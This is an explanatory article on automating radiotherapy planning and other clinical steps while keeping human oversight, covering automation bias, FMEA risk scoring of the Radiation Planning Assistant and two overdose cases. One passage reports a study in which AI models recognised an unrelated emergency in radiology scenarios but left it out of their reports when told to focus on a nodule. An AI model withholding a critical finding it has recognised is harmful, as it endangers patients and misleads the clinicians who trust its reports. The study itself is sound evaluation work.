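# Automating clinical workflows step by step while people must still oversee them

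## How automating a clinical process changes the work left to people

Much hospital care is a chain of tasks, called workflow steps, in which each step produces something the next one uses. A doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist checks the prescription and releases the dose, and a nurse gives it to the patient. Hospitals have long used software for steps that follow fixed rules, such as checking a prescription for dangerous drug combinations. They now also have software for steps that used to need a specialist's trained eye. Hospitals rarely automate a whole chain at once. Software takes over one step, then later another, while staff still enter the data it needs, approve its output and deal with the patients it cannot handle. A task that a person still has to do after software has taken over other steps is called a remaining task.

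The remaining human task that matters most for safety is oversight, which is the duty to notice an automated step's errors and the power to correct them. A hospital that automates a specialist's work usually keeps someone to check the result, and relies on that check when judging whether the arrangement is safe. But checking a result is a different job from producing it, and a person may be good at one and bad at the other. Radiotherapy planning is a good place to study this difference because its steps are well defined, a particular profession is responsible for each, and software can now do several of them.

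### Radiotherapy planning by hand

Radiotherapy treats cancer with radiation, most often with beams that a machine aims from outside the body. Planning means working out how to deliver a high dose, measured in gray (Gy), to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out who does what in American clinics.

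Preparation for radiotherapy starts with a planning CT, a three-dimensional X-ray image. Radiation therapists take the scan on a written order from the radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, with the patient lying in the position that treatment will require. They also fix a reference point, the isocentre, which ties the image to marks on the patient's skin. A mistake at this stage can carry through to every later step.

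The oncologist then outlines the visible tumour on the image, slice by slice, along with the surrounding tissue that may hold cancer cells. Together these make up the clinical target volume. The planner, who is often a dosimetrist (a specialist in building treatment plans) and sometimes a medical physicist, can outline healthy organs such as the bladder and rectum, but the oncologist must still review every outline.

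Patients lie in a slightly different position each time, and their organs shift from day to day. The planner therefore adds a safety margin of a few millimetres to the clinical target volume to create the planning target volume (PTV). In the prostate protocol used in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), the margin is 4 mm towards the back, where the rectum lies, and 6 mm in every other direction. When the team entered 3 mm in every direction instead, the plans met their dose goals for the smaller target. Measured against the correct target, however, the median dose covering 98% of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the protocol's minimum of 57 Gy.

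Only the oncologist writes the prescription, which states the part of the body, the total dose, the number of sessions and the technique. The oncologist should write it before planning begins, ideally before the scan. In the prostate protocol, the prescribed dose is 60 Gy to the prostate, and 47 Gy to the seminal vesicles and pelvic lymph nodes in patients who need those treated.

The planner uses the outlines, margins and prescription to build the dose plan, which sets the beam angles, shapes and intensities. Optimisation software searches for settings that cover the target with the prescribed dose and keep each organ within its dose limit. The prostate protocol, for instance, allows at most 3% of the rectum to receive 60 Gy. Where these goals conflict, the planner and the oncologist work out a compromise and record it.

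The oncologist reviews whether the finished plan makes medical sense, looking at the outlines, the coverage of the tumour and the dose to each organ. A medical physicist then checks that the plan uses the right scan, that its dose matches the prescription, and that a separate calculation agrees with the planned dose to within 5%. The order varies between clinics, and the clinic in *Longitudinal evaluation of workflow optimization in radiotherapy* does the physics review first.

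Before the first session, the therapists run their own check, which deliberately repeats the physicist's check of the prescription and the isocentre. Then they position the patient and deliver the treatment. A physicist or a deputy reviews the records at least once every five sessions, and again after the last one.

### The Radiation Planning Assistant

Much of the world lacks the staff for this work. The study protocol for *ARCHERY*, an observational study of AI-based planning for three common cancers, cites an estimate that the world would need another 30,000 radiation oncologists, 22,000 medical physicists and 80,000 treatment radiographers by 2035.

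The Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), a web-based system from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, is one response to that shortage. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* (Court, Smit and colleagues, 2026) describes how a clinic uses it. Someone fills in a service request with the oncologist's prescription and the treatment technique, and uploads the planning CT. The RPA outlines the target and organs and produces a preliminary plan. The clinic loads that plan into its own planning system, recalculates the dose for its own machine, makes any changes it wants and sends the plan through its usual reviews. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access to Cancer Care* reports that physicians around the world who reviewed the system's outlines and plans for four parts of the body found them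 acceptable with minor edits or none. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the RPA, and *Global spotlight editorial* (Kovalchuk, Court and colleagues, 2026) reports early clinical use in South Africa.

A prototype for planning radiotherapy for prostate and cervical cancer automates every step from the uploaded scan to the finished plan. The user first fills in a form with the targets, total dose, number of sessions and planning target volume (PTV) margins, and someone with an oncologist's access rights approves it. The form rejects numbers outside a permitted range, but it accepts wrong values within that range.

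People still do the first and last steps of the process, and in some versions a few in between. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe these steps in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*. An oncologist approves the service request, which nobody can alter later without starting a new plan. A user, most likely the therapist who took the scan, answers six yes-or-no questions about it, including questions about image quality and whether the software has found the isocentre. For head-and-neck and cervical cancers, a doctor or dosimetrist can correct the outlines, and someone, probably a physicist, then approves them slice by slice before the software plans the dose. Dosimetrists have lost more work than any other profession involved in the old process.

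### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before it reached radiotherapy. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

The argument begins with the designer. A designer who thinks of the human operator as unreliable and inefficient will automate whatever can be automated. The operator gets the rest, the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". Nobody picked these tasks because people do them well, and often nobody has thought about how to support them. (Bainbridge adds that designers make errors too, and that those errors are a major source of trouble in running a plant.)

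Most of the remaining work is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge also fades, because people retain what they use and learn from seeing whether it worked. The operator taking over also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which operators of manual plants used to acquire by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. And operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

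Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for long when very little happens on it, so an alarm has to do it, and then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Even with perfect attention, the operator would face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and the operator cannot verify those decisions in real time, only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

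The irony in the title is that automation removes the easy parts of a job and can make the hard parts harder. The most successful systems seldom need a person to step in, yet they may need the most spending on training the people who stand by.

Some of this plainly does not hold in a radiotherapy department. A plant operator may have seconds or minutes to act, but a finished plan does not change while a physicist thinks about it. Bainbridge grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) similarly question how well the findings apply to office work, since most research on people and automation concerns the control of complex technical systems, often in emergencies.

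The argument about knowledge applies better to clinical work. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise an automated plant relied on skills they had gained by running it by hand, which their successors would never have. The same could happen to reviewers of treatment plans. Stefania Pallotta, a medical physicist in Florence whom Kovalchuk and colleagues interviewed, accepts that some practical abilities may decline, especially where staff use the software passively, but expects expertise to change rather than disappear.

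Automating a step can also remove a layer of review, which is easy to overlook. Bainbridge remarks that manual operators notice odd behaviour in whatever they have to look at to do their job. Similarly, Xia and colleagues ask planners to confirm, while planning, that they have the right patient's scan, that the side of the body matches the prescription and that the outlines look reasonable. When software does the planning, nobody makes these checks unless the clinic gives them to someone else.

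### Stages and levels of automation

An "automated" step may be one that a machine does only in part. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A machine can take on each stage to a different degree, rated from 1 to 10. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it decides and acts without involving anyone.

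When the RPA is used to outline organs and targets, acquiring the information remains partly manual, because a person takes the scan, uploads it and vouches for its quality. The software does the analysis, such as working out which parts of the image belong to the bladder. How far the decision and action stages are automated depends on the version. For cervical cancer, the version that Nealon and colleagues tested is at level 5, because it proposes a set of outlines that a person can edit and must approve before the software plans the dose. The newer prototype is closer to level 7, because it draws the outlines and plans on them straight away, so people first see the outlines together with the finished plan. The outlines may be equally good in both versions, but with the prototype people can object only after the plan is made, and changing an outline then requires a new plan.

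The rating also depends on how much of the process the step includes. If the step is the whole process, even the prototype's output is at level 5, because no clinic should treat a patient on a plan that the oncologist and the physicist have not approved. Two people can therefore correctly describe the same system as highly automated or as firmly under human control.

Vu and colleagues summarise the usual finding that as the level of automation rises, people feel less workload, but they also know less about what is going on and are more likely to miss a failure. Replying to comments by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. It is safer to use the levels to describe what software does than to predict how its users will perform.

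### Forms of oversight, and how they weaken

Clinics organise oversight in three main ways.

Under case-by-case approval, a person must accept each output before it takes effect. The oncologist's signature on a plan is one example, and software can enforce this requirement. *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to generate an initial plan check checklist* describes a department whose records system blocks treatment until both the oncologist and the physicist have approved the plan. This kind of approval ensures that someone sees every case, but it takes up that person's time.

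Under exception review, a person sees only the cases the system flags. Hospital monitoring often works this way, with software tracking many patients and calling a nurse to a few. People have far less to check, but no one sees the cases that the system gets wrong and doesn't flag. Bainbridge raised this problem by asking who monitors the alarm system.

In a sample audit, a person checks some of the system's decisions after they have taken effect, as when a pharmacist rereads fifty of last month's automatic renewals. The audit can protect later patients by showing how often the system errs, but it comes too late to stop errors from reaching the patients in the sample.

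The forms of oversight can be combined, but none of them works unless the reviewer can act on what they find. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes the experience of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. A sepsis alert had flagged a patient with dangerously low blood pressure, and the protocol called for rapid intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in the patient's lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, but he did not have the power to change the treatment himself. A doctor who happened to overhear the argument ordered a drug instead.

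The more common worry is that the reviewer will not notice an error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking the evidence oneself, as when a doctor reads "normal" on the screen and stops looking for signs of disease. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often or less closely because it is usually right, as when a physicist measures the margins on the first twenty automated plans, finds them all correct and stops measuring. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) note in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case as normal, and that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

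In practice, complacency and automation bias overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, points out that researchers had usually treated them separately, and proposes a single account based on attention. The distinction still helps anyone judging a review process, because the remedies differ. The clinic has to change what reviewers look at if they never open the relevant view, and how they weigh what they see if they notice the discrepancy but side with the software.

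### How far clinical automation has gone in 2026

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. This shift has gone much further in some kinds of work than in others.

| Field | What software does in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | Outlines tumours and organs, routinely in some centres; produces whole plans in fewer | Enter the prescription, correct outlines, review plans, handle unusual cases |
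| Medication | Warns of unsafe prescriptions by fixed rules; renews some prescriptions in a Utah pilot | Choose nearly all new treatment, respond to warnings, give most drugs |
| Imaging | Flags suspected disease, such as lung cancer on a chest X-ray | Examine the image, accept or reject the flag, settle the diagnosis |
| Clinical documentation | Listens to the visit and drafts the note; drafts messages to patients | Accept, reject or revise the draft |

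The averages don't show how sharply the use of AI can differ between tasks within a single department. At the National Cancer Center in Beijing, the physicist Jianrong Dai told Kovalchuk and colleagues, an AI model outlined the targets and organs of all 11,519 patients in the previous year, and physicians reviewed the outlines and changed them where necessary. AI helped plan the dose for only 1,584 of those patients (13.8%), and only by predicting starting goals for the optimisation. A 2021 survey by Pallotta's group found that nearly half of Italian centres had access to automated planning, but only about a third used it on patients. Pallotta blames cost, the work of setting up the systems and a lack of training.

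Automating a step also doesn't always free much time. Scientific American reports that studies of tools that write visit notes have found savings ranging from almost nothing to 22 minutes a day. At Mount Sinai hospital in New York, an AI agent phones patients before a heart procedure, which nurses used to do. The head of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but one of the hospital's nurses told the city council that nurses still have to check its work.

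## Mapping the process and scoring what can fail

Before a clinic automates a step, it needs to know everything the person doing that step contributes, including work that isn't in any job description. The usual way to find out is to map the process. Staff can then ask what could go wrong at each step, how much harm it would do and whether anyone would notice.

### Drawing the map

A process map is a diagram of the steps in a process and the information that passes between them. *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016), from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, explains how to draw one for radiotherapy. Its example map is shaped like a tree lying on its side. The trunk follows the patient through the department, the boughs are the main parts of the process, such as imaging and dose planning, and the branches and twigs are the tasks within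 each part. Coloured arrows run between boughs wherever a later task relies on an earlier one. Too much detail hides these connections, and too little leaves out important steps, so the team should adjust the map until it is useful.

The people who do the work, from the oncologists to the staff who maintain the machines, should draw the process map together. Copying another hospital's map would save time, but the map might not fit, because two clinics with the same equipment can work quite differently.

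The hardest things to record are the checks people make without being asked. A dosimetrist who outlines the bladder by hand has to look at every slice that contains it, and may notice a metal hip, or a scan that stops a few centimetres short, and ask someone about it. No procedure lists this as a task. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) includes the loss of such checks among the new risks that automation can bring.

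Staff may not think to mention such checks in a meeting, so someone should also watch them work. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) did this in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* to test maps that two hospital teams had drawn of how patients receive the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories and watched nurses prepare doses. The main steps on the teams' maps matched what the researcher saw. Incident reports are another good source if they record who caught each error and how.

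Once a clinic knows that staff have been making a check incidentally, it can ask someone to make it deliberately. The RPA prompts the user to say whether the scan shows enough of the patient and whether there are problems, such as earlier radiotherapy or an artificial hip, that can make the software outline the bones incorrectly. This restores the lost check only for problems that the designers anticipated.

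A general-purpose AI model may leave out an emergency when its task is narrow, even though it can describe almost anything in an image or a report. Shin (2026) tested this in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* by writing 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When told to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the emergency almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of scenarios, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four, in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models ever mentioned the emergency.

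In the last result the models were simply following instructions, but the work-up result is more worrying because a doctor could easily make that request without meaning to exclude anything. When three larger models were tested on 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 left the emergency out of every usable answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out of nearly all, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it at least 83% of the time, even when told to stick to the nodule. Newer models have since replaced most of these, the scenarios were text written for the test, and other language models judged the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to a hospital today. The results still show that a model can recognise a finding and not report it.

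Shin also gave a second model GPT-4o mini's reports, all of which had omitted the emergency, and told it to look for anything critical that was missing. The second model caught every omission, but raised a false alert on 3 of 24 scenarios that had no emergency.

People have the same weakness, so the dosimetrist's incidental check was never dependable either. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla the experimenters had added.

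### Scoring each failure

Once the map is finished, the team can begin failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that industry developed to find weak points before anything goes wrong. For each step, the team lists the failure modes (the specific ways the step can go wrong) and the possible causes of each. It then gives every entry three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen, severity (S) is how much harm it would do if nobody corrected it, and detectability (D) is how likely it is to go unnoticed, so a high D score means the failure is hard to detect.

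Huq and colleagues tie the scores to percentages and clinical effects. Some points on their scales are:

| Score | Occurrence | Severity | Failures that go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | No effect | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.1% | Minor dose error | 1% |
| 7 | Under 1% | Potentially serious side effects or an underdosed tumour | 10% |
| 9 | Under 5% | Possibly very serious side effects or underdose | 20% |
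| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophic | Over 20% |

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, RPN = O × S × D, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team works down the list from the highest number, deciding where to change the process or add a check. Huq and colleagues also sort the list by severity alone, so that a catastrophic failure isn't ranked low just because it is rare.

The most dangerous errors are often medium-sized, because they are large enough to hurt the patient but small enough to look normal. A tiny dose error does little harm, and a huge one is rare and easy to see. Huq and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show that the risk priority number is highest for errors between these extremes.

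### What Kisling and colleagues found

Kisling and colleagues applied the method to the RPA's planning of a simple four-beam treatment for cervical cancer. Three physicists and an oncologist mapped 30 steps in four parts: taking the scan, filling in the order with the prescription, creating the plan and approving it. Only plan creation was fully automatic. The physicists then found 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes, and scored each cause separately because the same failure can have both common and rare causes. Six physicists at four centres in South Africa and Botswana that intended to use the RPA reviewed the list and found no major mismatch with their own practice.

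The team had already run the software on about 500 patient scans, so it could base some occurrence scores on data. For example, a failure that happened twice in those tests scored 6. But most of the listed failures never happened in testing, so the physicists had to estimate the scores for those.

They then scored everything again with three kinds of quality check added to a clinic's usual ones:

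- A second program repeats a step by a different method. One program finds the isocentre by searching for bright markers near the patient's skin, another looks for bright objects that form a triangle, and the software flags the plan for a person if they disagree.
- The software compares the plan with expected values. The size of each beam should fall within the usual range, for instance, and the angle of the collimator, which shapes the beam, should always be 0.
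- People answer specific questions about the scan and the order, and a document guides the physicist through checking the finished plan.

These checks make failures easier to notice but not rarer or less harmful, so only the D scores changed. The team rated each check as very, moderately or somewhat effective against a given failure, and assumed it would leave 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively, of the previously undetected cases undetected. If 10% of cases had gone undetected (a D score of 7), a very effective check would cut that to 2% (a D score of 5).

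At least one of the added checks covered 79 of the 113 causes. The average risk priority number fell from 91 to 68 and the highest from 504 to 315, while the number of causes scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7. Some of the highest-scoring entries were:

| Failure and cause | O × S × D before | O × S × D after |
|---|---|---|
| Software picks the wrong isocentre because wires or other markers confuse it | 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 | 7 × 9 × 5 = 315 |
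| Software puts the edges of a beam in the wrong place | 10 × 7 × 6 = 420 | 10 × 7 × 4 = 280 |
| Physician does not review the plan comprehensively | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 |
| Software picks the wrong isocentre through an algorithm error | 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 | 4 × 9 × 4 = 144 |
| Staff scan too small an area | 5 × 8 × 7 = 280 | 5 × 8 × 6 = 240 |
| Physician leaves the default prescription in place by mistake | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 |

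All of these improvements are predictions, since the team estimated how well each check would work and did not measure it. (Court and colleagues have since measured how often physicists catch wrong margins, and found their review unreliable.)

### The two failures that did not improve

Of the 15 causes that scored 200 or more, the added checks covered all but two: the missing physician review and the unchanged prescription.

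A clinic relies on the physician's review to catch the software's errors, but it is very hard for anyone else to tell whether that review took place. A signature looks the same whether the oncologist studied the plan for ten minutes or ten seconds. Software can block the release of an unsigned plan, and could even record how long the plan was open, but neither would prove that the oncologist examined it. The clinic also cannot simply give the job to someone else, because the group's earlier work had shown that non-specialists are unlikely to spot badly shaped beams reliably, even with correct examples for comparison.

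The prescription problem begins with a form that already contains the usual dose. If the oncologist wants a different dose for one patient but forgets to change it, the software will copy the wrong number into every later step. A check against expected values will pass it because it matches the usual dose, and a physicist who knows the protocol will see nothing odd. The opposite mistake, changing the default when it was right, scored only 162 (3 × 9 × 6), partly because the team thought it easier to detect. Only the oncologist knows the intended dose, so a second program can't catch the error unless the oncologist has also recorded that dose somewhere else. Removing the default would force a deliberate choice for every patient, but could also lead to more typing errors.

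The pattern extends beyond these two. The added checks missed eight of the 22 causes with a severity of 9 or 10, and seven of those eight were human errors. Kisling and colleagues concluded that clinics should automate some of the checks, train users in how the system can fail, and keep the full reviews by physicians and physicists.

A later study reached a similar result for a workflow with even less human involvement. De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, asked teams at eight European centres to score the risks of an imaginary system that does everything between the scan and a final manual review. The manual review was the riskiest step, scoring 0.46 on a scale with a maximum of 1, adjusted for how harshly each centre scored. Automatic outlining scored 0.44, automatic planning 0.25, and the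 software that passes work from one step to the next 0.07. The teams worried that reviewers would lose skill and find subtle errors harder to spot. The imaginary system had no automatic checks, so the final review had to catch every error. A real system with such checks might score as less risky.

### When automation removes errors

Some failures disappear when people stop doing a step, especially if the step consists of copying numbers. *Integration of automation into an existing clinical workflow to improve efficiency* (Thomas, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from the University of Colorado. Total body irradiation is given, for example, before a stem cell transplant, and the clinic usually planned it without a CT scan. A planner copied the prescription and the patient's thickness into a spreadsheet, looked up several factors in tables, and typed the results into the planning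 system. Treatment dates were fixed, so planners were often under pressure to finish quickly.

Over about six years, staff filed 35 incident reports about these treatments, 24 of them about planning. One planner entered 531 monitor units (a measure of the machine's radiation output) instead of 231. Another used the children's worksheet for an adult. In a third case, someone copied a plan to a backup machine without changing the dose rate. Physicists or therapists caught the errors in their checks before treatment, so none reached a patient.

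The department kept its spreadsheet and wrote a program to pass the numbers between it and the planning system. Average planning time fell from 45 minutes to under 20, though only three cases were timed each way. Staff reported no planning incidents in the next two quarters, down from about one a quarter. If the reports came at random, two clear quarters would have roughly a one in seven chance of occurring without any improvement.

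The better reason to believe in the change is that the program took over work like copying numbers, which has one right answer, unlike deciding where the edge of a beam should go. The team could test the program by replanning 25 earlier patients and comparing the results with the old plans. The automation stops at the same place as in the RPA, because a planner still types the prescription and the patient's thickness into a form. If either is wrong, the program will calculate the wrong treatment.

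Automating the outlining step can bring similar gains. In *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto-segmentation*, Cavus, Bulens and colleagues (2024) found that an automatic workflow had a lower risk than a manual one for eight failure modes, seven of which had severity scores of 7 or more.

### How far to trust the scores

A risk priority number is a judgment that a small group of people agreed on in a meeting, not a measurement. Kisling and colleagues acknowledge that the method is subjective and that its results may not match the system's true risk. At De Kerf's eight centres, scores for the same imaginary system varied widely even after the adjustment. Scores also depend on which checks the team assumes are already in place. Huq and colleagues assumed there were none, so that they could design new ones, while Kisling and colleagues assumed a clinic with normal physics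 review. *Failure mode and effect analysis for linear accelerator‐based paraspinal stereotactic body radiotherapy* gives this as one reason outlining errors ranked highest in Huq's analysis but low in its own. A clinic can compare its own scores before and after a change, but it shouldn't compare them with another hospital's.

A team can only score the failures it thinks of. Shebl and colleagues compared the two antibiotic teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents from the hospitals' database. Thirteen involved a type of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had included. The teams' scores also showed no significant correlation with the ratings in the database. This is weaker evidence against the scores, because there were few incidents to compare and people don't report everything.

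Successive analyses of the RPA have each found more ways it can fail. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) reports that a follow-up to Kisling's study listed 290 failure modes, 126 of them unique to automation. Nair's team then asked four language models for more and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, had 79 new ones. The three that scored highest all concerned responsibility. The top one, with a score of 360 (8 × 5 × 9), was a user skipping the quality checks on the assumption that the software or a colleague had already done them. The other two were staff silently leaving the job to each other and a clinic never naming anyone to check the outlines. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) resolves part of this problem by making whoever approves an automatic outline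 responsible for its clinical use.

The models were less useful for scoring. They gave the new failure modes an average score of 110, while the experts gave them an average of 36.

The arithmetic also has problems. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without measuring how far apart they are, so a severity of 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues argue that multiplying such numbers is invalid. In their example, a failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detectability 8 scores 192, and so does one with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detectability 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first score to 256 but the second to only 216.

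The wrong-isocentre entry in Kisling's table shows how misleading a percentage change in the risk priority number can be. The entry's D score fell from 8 to 5, which cut its risk priority number by 38%. But on Huq's scale, a D score of 8 means that 15% of cases go undetected and a 5 means that 2% do, so the team was predicting that the checks would cut undetected cases by 87%. For the same reason, the fall in the average risk priority number from 91 to 68 does not mean that patients became 25% safer. Risk priority numbers are good enough for deciding what to look at first, but a team that wants to know how much risk remains should use the percentages behind the scores.

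The method scores failures one at a time, although they affect each other. Many of the D scores in Kisling's table rely on somebody reviewing the plan properly. If the oncologist signs without looking, every error the oncologist would have caught becomes harder to detect, but the scores for those errors stay the same. An added check can also change how people behave. Two groups of RPA users in South Africa told Nair's team that staff could become complacent if they believed the software had already checked everything, which would cancel some of the benefit of the automatic checks. Huq and colleagues follow the scoring with a fault tree to see how failures combine. This diagram traces a bad outcome back to the errors and failed checks that would let it happen.

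## Tracing how an error gets past several checks

A fault tree shows how an error could get past several checks. After an accident, investigators can find out how one actually did by asking everyone involved what they saw. In two well-documented cases, one involving an antibiotic and the other radiotherapy, several trained people handled a wrong number, and each person had a reason to accept it.

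### The Septra overdose

In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections was in the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) calls him Pablo Garcia. That evening he received 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra, which most accounts round to 39, instead of the one he was due. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he describes the hospital as "a completely wired environment".

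The hospital dosed children under 40 kg by weight, so the doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram for the boy, who weighed 38.6 kg. The computer worked this out as 193 mg, but a tablet contains 160 mg. Hospital rules did not let the pharmacist round the dose down that far, so he asked the doctor to change the order to 160 mg. The error began when the doctor reopened the order and typed 160 while the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. The computer multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight, which gave a dose of 6,176 mg, or more than 38 tablets.

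The doctor saw the number the pharmacist had asked for. The doctor then clicked past a warning about the dose, as doctors there did with many warnings.

The next check was supposed to be a fresh look by the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that Chan had to approve every order for a child before a nurse could act on it. But Chan had just asked for 160, and the order that came back had 160 in it, so he approved it, clicking past a warning as he did.

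The order then went to a robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot takes drugs off the shelves, seals them in barcoded packets and bundles them for delivery to the wards. It packed the 38½ tablets as a single dose. Nicholas Carr argues on his blog, Rough Type, that a pharmacist or technician filling the order by hand would almost certainly have noticed something odd. A pharmacist used to check the robot's work, but the hospital had stopped requiring this.

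The last person who could stop the error was the nurse, Brooke Levitt, who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was working outside her usual ward. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the first packet instead. The scanner confirmed that the intended dose was 39 tablets. Levitt wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. About six hours later, a doctor who had been called because the boy was numb and tingling noticed the dose in his record. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

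Levitt was the only person in the chain who reacted to the tablets themselves, which filled half a cup. She was right to doubt the dose, but the barcode scan convinced her it was correct. The scan compared the packet with the order, and they matched because the robot had filled the order exactly. The match seemed to her like independent confirmation of the dose, but the scan could not detect an error in the order itself.

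The pseudonymous physician Skeptical Scalpel (2015), in *The downsides of automating health care*, lists contributing causes including a complicated ordering program, a busy pharmacy, an unfamiliar ward and too many warnings. Fixing any of them might have helped. But after Chan approved the order, no later step was designed to check whether it was what the doctor had meant.

### The Glasgow overdose

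Lisa Norris was 15 when the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow treated her for a rare brain tumour. Between 5 and 31 January 2006 she received far more radiation than her doctors intended, according to the Scottish Executive's official investigation, *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006). The International Commission on Radiological Protection's *Minimizing the Risk of Unintended Exposure from Newer Radiation Therapy Technologies* explains the sequence of events.

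Her oncologist prescribed 35 Gy to the brain and spine in 20 sessions, or 1.75 Gy per session, followed by a further course to the tumour alone. The centre gave this kind of treatment only about six times a year.

Planning a treatment there used to take two steps. The planning software calculated how many monitor units of output would deliver 1 Gy, and someone then multiplied that number by the prescribed dose per session. In May 2005 the centre upgraded its computer system. For most treatments, the software now calculated the monitor units for the full prescribed dose and sent them on electronically, so nobody had to multiply. Treatments of the brain and spine stayed on the old paper form, which still included the multiplication.

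Suppose 1 Gy takes 100 monitor units. Under the old method, the planner wrote 100 on the form and the next person multiplied it by 1.75 to get 175. After the upgrade, the software could produce 175 directly. If the planner wrote 175 on the form, the next person would multiply it again.

This happened with the two beams aimed at Norris's head. The junior planner let the software calculate for the prescribed dose, as it now did for most patients. A radiographer (the British term for a radiation therapist) found a number in the usual box and scaled it up as the form required. The planner had also used the wrong number of sessions, which made the multiplier about 1.67 instead of 1.75. In the example, 175 becomes 292. Norris received 2.92 Gy per session to the head instead of 1.75 Gy, an excess of 67%.

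A more senior planner checked the calculations and missed the error. Repeating the multiplication from the number on the form would have produced the same overdose. That cannot fully explain the failure, because the check also missed the wrong number of sessions, which anyone could have found by looking at the prescription. The centre had broken its own rules by giving such a complex plan to a junior planner. The supervisor seems to have waited for questions, and the planner did not know there was anything to ask. Radiotherapy physics staffing across Scotland was below 60% of the recommended level.

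After 19 sessions, Norris's head had received about 55 Gy. Most accounts put the overdose at 58%, measured against the 35 Gy intended for all 20 sessions. Norris died that October, but there was no finding that the overdose killed her, according to STV News' *Cancer patient given double the radiation dose required*.

The fault had been waiting for months. Epstein (2010), in *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?*, uses the official report to list all five brain-and-spine plans made after the upgrade:

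| Plan | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | The planner did not enter the prescribed dose in the software, contrary to the new procedure | Correct dose, by luck |
| November 2005 | The prescription was exactly 1 Gy per session, so multiplying changed nothing | Correct dose, by luck |
| December 2005 | Norris's plan | Overdose |
| January 2006 | A senior planner saw that the printout was for 1.75 Gy and the form was for 1 Gy | Corrected |
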